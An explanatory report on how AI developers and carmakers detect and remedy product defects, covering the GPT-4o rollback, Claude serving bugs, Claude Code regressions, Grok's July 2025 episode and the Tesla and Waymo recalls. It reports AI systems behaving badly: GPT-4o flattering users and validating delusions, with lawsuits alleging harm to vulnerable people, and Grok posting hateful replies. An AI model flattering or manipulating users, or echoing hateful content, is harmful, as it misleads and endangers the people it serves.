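Open conversations add work during a rollback. Servers cache intermediate results from each conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again at every message. The old model can't reuse results computed with the new model's weights, so after the switch it has to process each continuing conversation from the beginning, while some of the machines are out of service.

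OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. That is consistent with this account, but the company did not say how long each part took.

A developer that uses several kinds of hardware has more to check. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for the same quality on all of them, so its engineers must validate changes on each. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered publicly whether the flexibility of using different chips was worth the lost speed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

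### Claude's faults of August and September 2025

Three faults made Claude's answers worse in the summer of 2025. Restoring old weights would not have fixed them, because all three were in the software that serves the model.

On August 5, Anthropic's router began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If one message was misrouted, the next ones in the conversation probably were too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. For Amazon's customers, the rate peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and had the fix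 running on every platform by September 18.

A second fault began on August 25, when engineers misconfigured some of the servers that use Google's chips. The model then occasionally produced text that didn't belong in the answer, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply. Anthropic restored the old configuration on September 2.

The third fault was in the code that picks the next piece of text. The model calculates a probability for each candidate using 16-bit numbers, which are compact but imprecise. The compiler, a program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format because the chip handles it faster. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different candidates as the most probable, and the code sometimes dropped the best candidate from the list.

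Anthropic had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on factors like whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

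Anthropic rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. They then made a forward fix, replacing the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Diagnosing the faults was harder than undoing the changes, because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its service status site, listed the routing error as resolved on September 9, more than a week before the correction had reached every platform.

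### Grok's four days offline

xAI switched off a feature in July 2025. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it released a software update that accidentally brought back instructions it had stopped using. They affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X, and told it to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post. Hateful posts could therefore get hateful replies, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

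xAI didn't restore the account until Saturday, July 12, according to Dataconomy (2025), though deleting a few lines of text should take minutes. Because the bot was off, the engineers could take their time tracing the instructions to their source, removing the old code and reorganizing the system around it. xAI also published the new system prompt.

On July 9, Musk gave another explanation, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If he was right, some of the fault lay in the model, and removing the instructions would not have fixed that part. The episode also shows that an old version is not necessarily safe, since the defect was the return of old instructions to a newer system.

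### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. An executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, including the instruction to write briefly. Businesses that called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

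The earliest change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disliked the result, so Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the default, and on April 7 the company changed it back.

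Restoring a default is among the simplest rollbacks. This one took 34 days because Anthropic had made the change deliberately and at first treated the complaints as a sign that it needed to explain the change better. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that on April 16 the company was still answering questions about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post on how to change the setting. By then it had already restored the default and fixed a separate bug.

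That bug dated from March 26. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that Claude can refer back to it. To save computing, Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without the reasons for its earlier steps, repeated itself and made odd choices. The servers could also reuse less of their cached work, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Human reviewers and several kinds of automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

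Anthropic released the fix on April 10 in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code. Part of Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, so the fix had to reach each computer, much as an update has to reach each Tesla. Anyone who kept using an earlier version presumably still had the bug. A developer has complete control over a model it hosts but less control over the programs customers install to use it.

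The table sets out these faults with the GPT-4o update.

| Fault | Began | Remedied | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27–29 | Prompt edit, then old weights |
| Grok, old instructions | July 7, 2025 | Off July 8, back July 12 | Feature switched off, code removed |
| Claude, wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4–18 | Forward fix to the router |
| Claude, stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Old configuration restored |
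| Claude, text selection | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Code rollback, then forward fix |
| Claude Code, lower effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Old default restored |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Forward fix to the program |
| Claude Code, brevity instruction | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Instruction removed |

Only the GPT-4o fix involved going back to earlier weights. The sample is small and possibly unusual, since it consists of eight faults that companies chose to explain in public, but it suggests that developers need to reverse changes to the surrounding software at least as often as changes to the model itself.

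### What a rollback needs in advance

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day partly because it had been running that version the week before. Older versions soon become less ready for use. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal on June 27, 2026, with 30 days' notice, and o3 on August 26, with 90 days' notice (The Decoder, 2026). It released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and set its removal from ChatGPT for October 14 (Jin, 2026, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию*, in Russian).

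A model no longer offered in the app may still be in storage, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models. But to roll back quickly, the developer also needs the system prompt, filter settings and serving code that it tested with those weights. Otherwise it will be assembling an untested combination. If a defect goes unnoticed for months, the last version without it may already be out of service.

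A rollback also needs spare computing capacity, because machines can't handle requests while they load a different model. Developers often have little to spare. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had capacity problems through much of July and August 2025, even before the worst of that summer's faults. The Decoder's report on the Claude Code complaints described an industry-wide shortage of computing power that was causing outages and raising prices.

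If all of a developer's machines are busy, it has to move them to the old model slowly or limit use during the switch. If the old model needs more computation per answer than the new one, the same machines may not be able to serve everyone even after the switch is complete. API customers who pinned the old version make the switch slightly easier, because their requests keep some machines running the old weights.

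The old version must also work with whatever the developer has built since. For example, in 2026 OpenAI removed Canvas, a ChatGPT side panel for editing text and previewing code, from the GPT-5.5 models and had them do the same work through special blocks in the chat. Paying users could still reach Canvas through older models for a time. If OpenAI rolled back to one of those older models after dismantling the panel, users could have neither tool unless engineers restored Canvas or adapted the old model to the new blocks. A conversation that fits in a new model's larger memory may also be too long for the old one.

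A rollback has to restore the prompt that suits the older model as well as the model itself. Anthropic wrote its brevity instruction for Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also applied it to the older Opus 4.6, whose score on the same evaluation also fell by 3%. Moving customers back to Opus 4.6 between April 16 and April 20 would therefore not have removed the defect. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

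## How long a defect runs before anyone acts

Tesla can send a remedy to most of its cars within weeks or months, and OpenAI restored an old model in about a day. Those times are measured from when the company begins to act, and by then people may have been using the defective product for days or years. Controlling a product from its maker's servers speeds up delivery of a remedy, but by itself does little to help anyone discover a defect or decide to remedy it.

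### Estimating exposure

Exposure is the amount of use a defective version gets before its maker remedies it. A simple formula gives a rough figure:

exposure ≈ users or vehicles × (detection time + decision time + ½ × delivery time)

Detection time ends when someone who can act recognizes the defect. Decision time runs from then until the maker starts delivering a remedy, so it includes building the remedy and any argument with a regulator. Delivery time runs from the first remedied unit to the last. The formula counts only half of delivery time because, if delivery proceeds evenly over ten days, the average user waits five.

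The table applies the formula to Tesla's Autopilot recall and OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

| | Autopilot recall | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or users | 2,031,220 cars | About 500 million weekly users |
| Detection and decision | 851 days | About 2 days |
| Delivery | About 110 days | About 1 day |
| Average time exposed | 906 days | 2.5 days |
| Exposure | 1.84 billion car-days | 1.25 billion user-days |
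| Share due to delivery | 6% | 20% |

For Autopilot, the 851 days run from August 13, 2021, when NHTSA opened its investigation, to December 12, 2023, when Tesla filed the defect report. NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023, according to its later letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). So NHTSA spent about 794 days establishing the defect, and the two then took about 57 days to agree what to do about it. The 110 days of delivery run from the filing to the end of March 2024, when almost 90% of the cars had the update.

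The Autopilot total counts many cars that didn't exist in August 2021, when NHTSA put the fleet at 765,000. It also leaves out the cars that waited past March. If the fleet grew evenly and the late cars are included, the total comes to about 1.4 billion car-days, and delivery accounts for about an eighth of it.

For GPT-4o, the two days run from Friday, when the release finished, to Sunday, when OpenAI noticed a problem. The rollback began on Monday, so the true figure could be up to a day longer. Doubling the speed of the rollback would have saved 125 million user-days, while noticing the problem a day earlier would have saved 500 million.

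Fast delivery of a fix still matters. In Tesla's camera cable recall, which needed a mechanic, the average car waited well over a year for its repair. A similar wait for the Autopilot fix would have increased exposure to that defect by half. Software updates have removed most of that wait, so nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the time it takes to find a defect and decide to act.

These totals measure exposure, not harm. A car counts for a full day even if it sits in a garage, and so does a person who only asks ChatGPT to convert cups to grams. Many weekly users also don't open ChatGPT every day. The two totals are similar because ChatGPT had about 250 times as many users as Tesla had cars, so the similarity doesn't show which defect was more dangerous. Estimating harm would require multiplying exposure by the harm done per day of use, which nobody knows for the GPT-4o update. For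 Autopilot, miles driven with the system on would be a better measure than car-days, and NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage in 2024.

The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The earliest crash on NHTSA's original list happened in Culver City, California, on January 22, 2018, 1,299 days before the investigation opened. Tesla reported a defect almost six years after that crash.

### Why the Autopilot case took 851 days

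NHTSA's investigation started with eleven crashes in which Teslas drove into scenes where emergency workers were dealing with an earlier incident. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to the agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flares, cones or emergency lights. All the cars were using either Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, or cruise control alone. The agency had no owner complaints about the problem.

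NHTSA asked Tesla and twelve other carmakers for data on their driver-assistance systems. In October 2021, it also asked Tesla about software updates meant to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. Tesla was therefore already using over-the-air updates to change the behavior under investigation two years before it reported a defect.

On June 8, 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it tests vehicles and studies the suspected defect in depth. By then it knew of 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Data from eleven of the crashes showed that all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.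 In nine of the eleven, the car gave no attention warning until the last minute before impact.

The Autopilot defect was hard to prove because no part had failed. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, and the drivers passed the check while apparently not watching the road. Tesla could reasonably say that the driver is responsible for watching the road. NHTSA answered that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse from the design. To support that, the agency had to show a pattern across many crashes and rule out other explanations for each one.

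It eventually examined 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which summarizes the case, sorts the other 467 into three types:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to;
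- 145 in which the car left a slippery road;
- 111 in which the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on.

Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. The agency compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

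In the defect report published by NHTSA, Tesla said that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It also wrote that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, and listed nine warranty claims that might be related.

Tesla made that decision on December 5, 2023. Two days later, new cars were leaving the factory with the remedy installed, and customers' cars began receiving it about five days after that. Tesla had been proposing software remedies since the October meetings, so it had some time to prepare. Even so, writing and sending the code took up little of the 851 days.

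Some of the delay is defensible. NHTSA would have had to prove its case in court if Tesla had refused a recall, and eleven crashes would have been weak evidence against a system in 765,000 cars. But the number of cars with the system more than doubled while NHTSA gathered evidence, and the agency could have pressed for stronger driver checks as soon as the 2022 analysis showed that people passed the existing ones without paying attention.

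### What regulators and carmakers can see

Only 12 of the 467 crashes in the Autopilot case appeared in owners' complaints to NHTSA, the traditional source of recalls. Tesla supplied 259, and 421 came from media reports or from reports required by a standing NHTSA order. These figures add up to more than 467 because many crashes appear in more than one source. NHTSA issued the order, which requires makers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, on June 29, 2021, six weeks before it opened the investigation. Without the order, the agency would probably have had far fewer cases to study.

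An owner can notice a slow camera or a sticking accelerator and complain about it, but a driver who has stopped watching the road is unlikely to see their inattention as a fault in the car, and may think the system is working well until a crash.

Carmakers with connected cars can collect evidence without waiting for complaints, but they miss some of it. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or another explosive safety device goes off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The car needs a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's own data. Tesla still knew more than most of the other carmakers they asked, which relied mainly on customers filing claims.

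### What AI developers can see

The developer of a hosted model appears to be much better placed than a carmaker to find a defect, because every conversation passes through its servers and so it already has the evidence. Developers can also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, measure how often people return, run automatic monitors over conversations and read complaints on social media. How soon they find a defect depends on whether any of these signals reveals it.

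Public complaints work well for catching conspicuous faults. After the April 2025 update, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Anyone could see the problem in a single answer and post it online. The update reached everyone within two days, so many people encountered the problem at once, and their complaints all pointed to the same change.

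Intermittent faults run longer before anyone acts. InfoQ reported that the three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 looked at first like normal variation in performance. A model's answers vary even when nothing is broken, so a user who gets a bad one can't tell whether there is a fault. One of the three, a routing error, ran for a month before Anthropic corrected it, even though programmers use Claude all day and readily complain when it gets worse.

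Averages can hide a rare fault. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautions that these are rough estimates, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

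Suppose a developer tries a new version on 10,000 users and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. At OpenAI's rate, about seven people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new version made those signs 50% more common, its group would have ten or eleven such people, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 280,000 more people every week. To detect it, the developer would need a much larger test and would have to be looking for those signs.

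### When users like the defect

Users may rate a defective model highly if they enjoy what it is doing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed that the user was being persecuted. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared at a severe level in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

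In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore count some of its worst conversations among its best. The problem also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the change could partly reflect who chose to give ratings. They measured potential rather than actual harm because they could rarely see what people did afterward. But several of them work at Anthropic, which gains nothing from finding this problem in its own product.

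Usage figures have the same weakness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish whether heavy use caused the problems or lonely people used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that judges an update by how often people come back will count some of that heavy use as success. People who tried the April update before its release were more likely to return every day.

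Even users who notice flattery may not report it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that some people dealt with it themselves by giving the chatbot a different persona or rewording their requests, while others found it harmless or even helpful. Flattery may also become harder to notice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports AI experts' warning that the April update was an obvious case and that later models may flatter people more skillfully.

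### From the first emails to a safer model

OpenAI took months to deal with the milder flattery that remained after the rollback, and with its effect on vulnerable people, although the general risk was already familiar. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she had tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

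The first signs of this problem came in March 2025, a month before the flattering update. Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company couldn't tell how common such conversations were because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

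OpenAI's April rollback didn't fix the model's excessive flattery, because the version it restored, from late March, had the same fault. Fortune reported at the time that Altman had publicly said "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because an older one would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. In October, the company updated its handling of users in distress and, according to OpenAI, added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusions or mania. By late 2025, it was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 came about five months after the emails, and the October update came more than six months after them.

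If the March version counts as defective and OpenAI made no smaller correction before August, the flattery lasted at least four months. With 500 million users, that is about 60 billion user-days, nearly 50 times the figure for the April update. The milder March version presumably did less harm per day, but it would have to be about 50 times less harmful for the two to have done equal total harm.

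Correcting a fault that users like can also cost the developer money, which makes the decision harder. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT made a crisis worse, since some of the people might have fallen ill anyway. Courts are now considering that question in individual cases:

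- In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025).
- In December 2025, the heirs of an 83-year-old from Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft over what they called "paranoid delusions", which they say led a former tech worker into a murder-suicide, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, reported.
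- On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so.

An earlier case bears on whether detection or decision caused the delay. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune, they allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI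 Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The parents' allegation and the Times' report that OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm could both be true if automatic filters scored his messages and nobody at the company acted on the scores. In that case, OpenAI already had the signal it needed, and more monitoring would not have helped without a rule about when to step in.

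## Checking whether the software fix worked

Tesla has recorded its Autopilot update as installed in 98.8% of the recalled cars. But finding out whether the update removed the defect requires tests of the new software and records of what happened on the road afterward.

The share of danger a recall removes is roughly the share of units remedied multiplied by the share of each unit's danger that the remedy eliminates. If the Autopilot update prevented every crash of the kind that worried NHTSA, the recall would have removed 98.8% of the danger. If it prevented half of them, the recall would have removed 49.4%, and updating every car would raise that only to 50%. Once nearly all units have the remedy, the amount of danger removed depends almost entirely on how well the remedy works.

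### What the Autopilot update changed

NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009) into the update on April 25, 2024, about four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had seen crashes in updated cars and worrying results in its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to switch on one part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

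The table shows the five parts of the update, as NHTSA described them in a letter to Tesla on May 6, 2024.

| Problem | What Tesla changed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the automatic steering by accident | New option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two; a nudge of the wheel then cancels cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers can turn it on and off |
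| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after starting Autopilot | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and the period it measures |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | The number depends on whether a cabin camera is available |
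| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The one-pull option matters most for crashes that follow an accidental nudge of the wheel. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the nudge. That gives the driver very little time to work out what has happened, so a car that slows down at once could help a lot.

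The option only helps people who have found it in a menu and turned it on. A car with the option off has the new software and presumably still counts as remedied. A safety remedy that is off by default is weak, and NHTSA's testers found that they could change the setting while driving. The case for leaving the choice to owners is that changing the controls of two million cars overnight could confuse drivers used to the old ones.

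### Twenty crashes and a covered camera

The agency tested the update at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver.

This preliminary test suggests that the update left an easy way around the camera. With the camera covered, the car presumably has to rely on signs that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and drivers in the earlier crashes had passed that check without watching the road. The test covered only one condition, so it doesn't show that the update did nothing in cars with a working, uncovered camera.

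NHTSA had also found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering. These are the same three types of crash the agency had identified before the recall. The document that opened the query lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes between the recall filing and the opening of the query come to fewer than five a month. Taken at face value, that is a drop of almost three quarters, which would make the update a considerable success.

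The comparison isn't sound, however. NHTSA called its count of 20 preliminary, and the count included only crashes of cars that already had the update, which many cars received weeks or months after the recall began. The agency may not yet have received or analyzed reports of some crashes. Even a complete count of 20 would be imprecise, because random variation makes it consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 12 to 31 crashes in a period of that length.

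Crash counts are also hard to interpret without mileage. If the new warnings led annoyed drivers to use Autopilot less, crashes would fall even if each mile with it on was as dangerous as before. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked how many warnings and suspensions drivers had received, how many cars had the one-pull option turned on, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the option would prevent.

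Those figures could settle much of the argument, but the public hasn't seen them. Tesla's first response arrived on July 1, 2024, and Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

Outsiders can still read the crash reports that carmakers must file, but these leave out a lot. On August 22, 2026, a 2021 Model Y crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit an SUV, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Model Y's driver lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The published data are redacted and don't separate Autopilot from Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. NHTSA's query excludes Full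 Self-Driving, so a reader can't tell whether this death is relevant to the recall.

Tesla has also changed its software in ways that make the remedy harder to judge. Besides adjusting the monitoring it had added in the recall, it released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and at high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA, which had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall, asked why these updates weren't part of the remedy. If crashes on wet roads have become rarer, the separate update may be the reason. Because Tesla can alter the remedy at any time, results from a 2024 test may not apply to the cars on the road now.

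It is unclear whether the query remains open. NHTSA's eight-month target for such investigations passed in December 2024. Tesla has stopped offering Autopilot on new cars and sells Full Self-Driving by subscription instead, so the query matters mainly for cars already on the road.

### When the car lacks the hardware

Some critics thought from the start that a software update was the wrong remedy. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, argued that it failed to address many of Autopilot's structural defects, including those in Tesla's driver-monitoring system, according to techyes' *Tesla autopilot recall nhtsa software safety problems*. The recall covers cars built as early as October 2012, and a software update can't add a camera to a car that lacks one.

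After reading NHTSA's letter, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with" (quoted in Transport Topics, *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

Tesla replied publicly in the defect report that NHTSA published, where it maintains that the driver operates the car at all times while the automatic steering is on, and must keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to step in. On that view, Autopilot needs to "further encourage" the driver to watch, not guarantee it, and software can do that with bigger warnings, more checks and suspensions. Tesla acknowledged that the added controls would vary with each car's hardware.

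The critics are right about the camera, but its absence only partly explains the modest remedy. NHTSA objected to weak checks on the driver combined with a system that works almost anywhere. Software alone can restrict where the system works, though better checks may require hardware. Tesla's report says the automatic steering is intended for controlled-access highways, unless it is operating with a separate feature for city streets. The company could have blocked it on other roads in cars that can't track the driver's eyes. It chose stricter warnings instead, which let owners keep a feature many liked.

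Software could probably also have fixed how Autopilot responded when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand. Autopilot resisted and then switched the automatic steering off. In NHTSA's tests, other makers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

A maker that can't add a sensor over the air can still improve safety by limiting what the product does, though it may not be willing to.

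### Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo's recall of 3,067 robotaxis for passing stopped school buses is a cleaner test, because Waymo owned all of them and had updated every one by November 17, 2025. The robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses after the update.

Waymo programs its cars to get out of the way of certain vehicles, including buses. It changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do in a software release dated August 20, 2025, which was widely deployed in mid-September. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, according to the defect report NHTSA published. Engineers found the cause in October. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release.

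The fix made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo validated it, then installed it in stages starting November 5. The company knew of no collisions related to the behavior the fix was meant to correct, but knew of 12 traffic citations, all issued between September 25 and November 14.

The violations continued in Austin, Texas, even though the recall had looked successful. At least five occurred there after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times and said the company refused. On November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving near schools at those times or planned to.

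Waymo should have agreed to keep its cars away from schools for a few hours a day, at least for a few weeks, while it checked the fix. It could have done so because it owned the cars. Waymo believed the defect was gone, but it had little experience running the new software on real streets, and a mistake could have killed a child.

One of the later incidents shows how a fix can fail without any fault in the new code. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report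 by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. The board had not yet determined the probable cause.

The recall addressed cars wrongly calculating that they were in the way. On January 12, the car waited and requested help, and a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The November software may well have worked as its engineers intended, but a child crossing the road would have been in the same danger as before. To prevent the January error, Waymo might have had to retrain its agents, show them better images, or program the car to stay put whenever a stop arm is out, regardless of the agent's answer.

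Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's safety board had considered how often people pass school buses when it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis are safer than people overall, but not to whether the remedy worked.

### What the Waymo query can show

NHTSA first opened an investigation after a media report about one Waymo car and a school bus, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the last car got the fix, the agency replaced that investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

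NHTSA wrote in its opening document that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), both the total and the number Waymo supplied are confidential. The only visible count is eight traffic citations from the Austin school district.

Other public counts are higher. Claims Journal reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools had documented six. The Austin count had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). NHTSA may have put most of these violations in the confidential columns, or it may count only citations in the visible one.

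A majority of violations coming after the fix may not mean that it failed, because the share depends heavily on how long each period was. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 13 weeks of school followed by the end of February. If violations had continued at the same rate through February and then stopped, about 59% would have come after the fix. If the fix had halved the rate, about 42% would have. But if violations continued into the autumn, a majority could have come after the fix even if it had greatly reduced the weekly rate. Without the dates and the total, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which of these happened.

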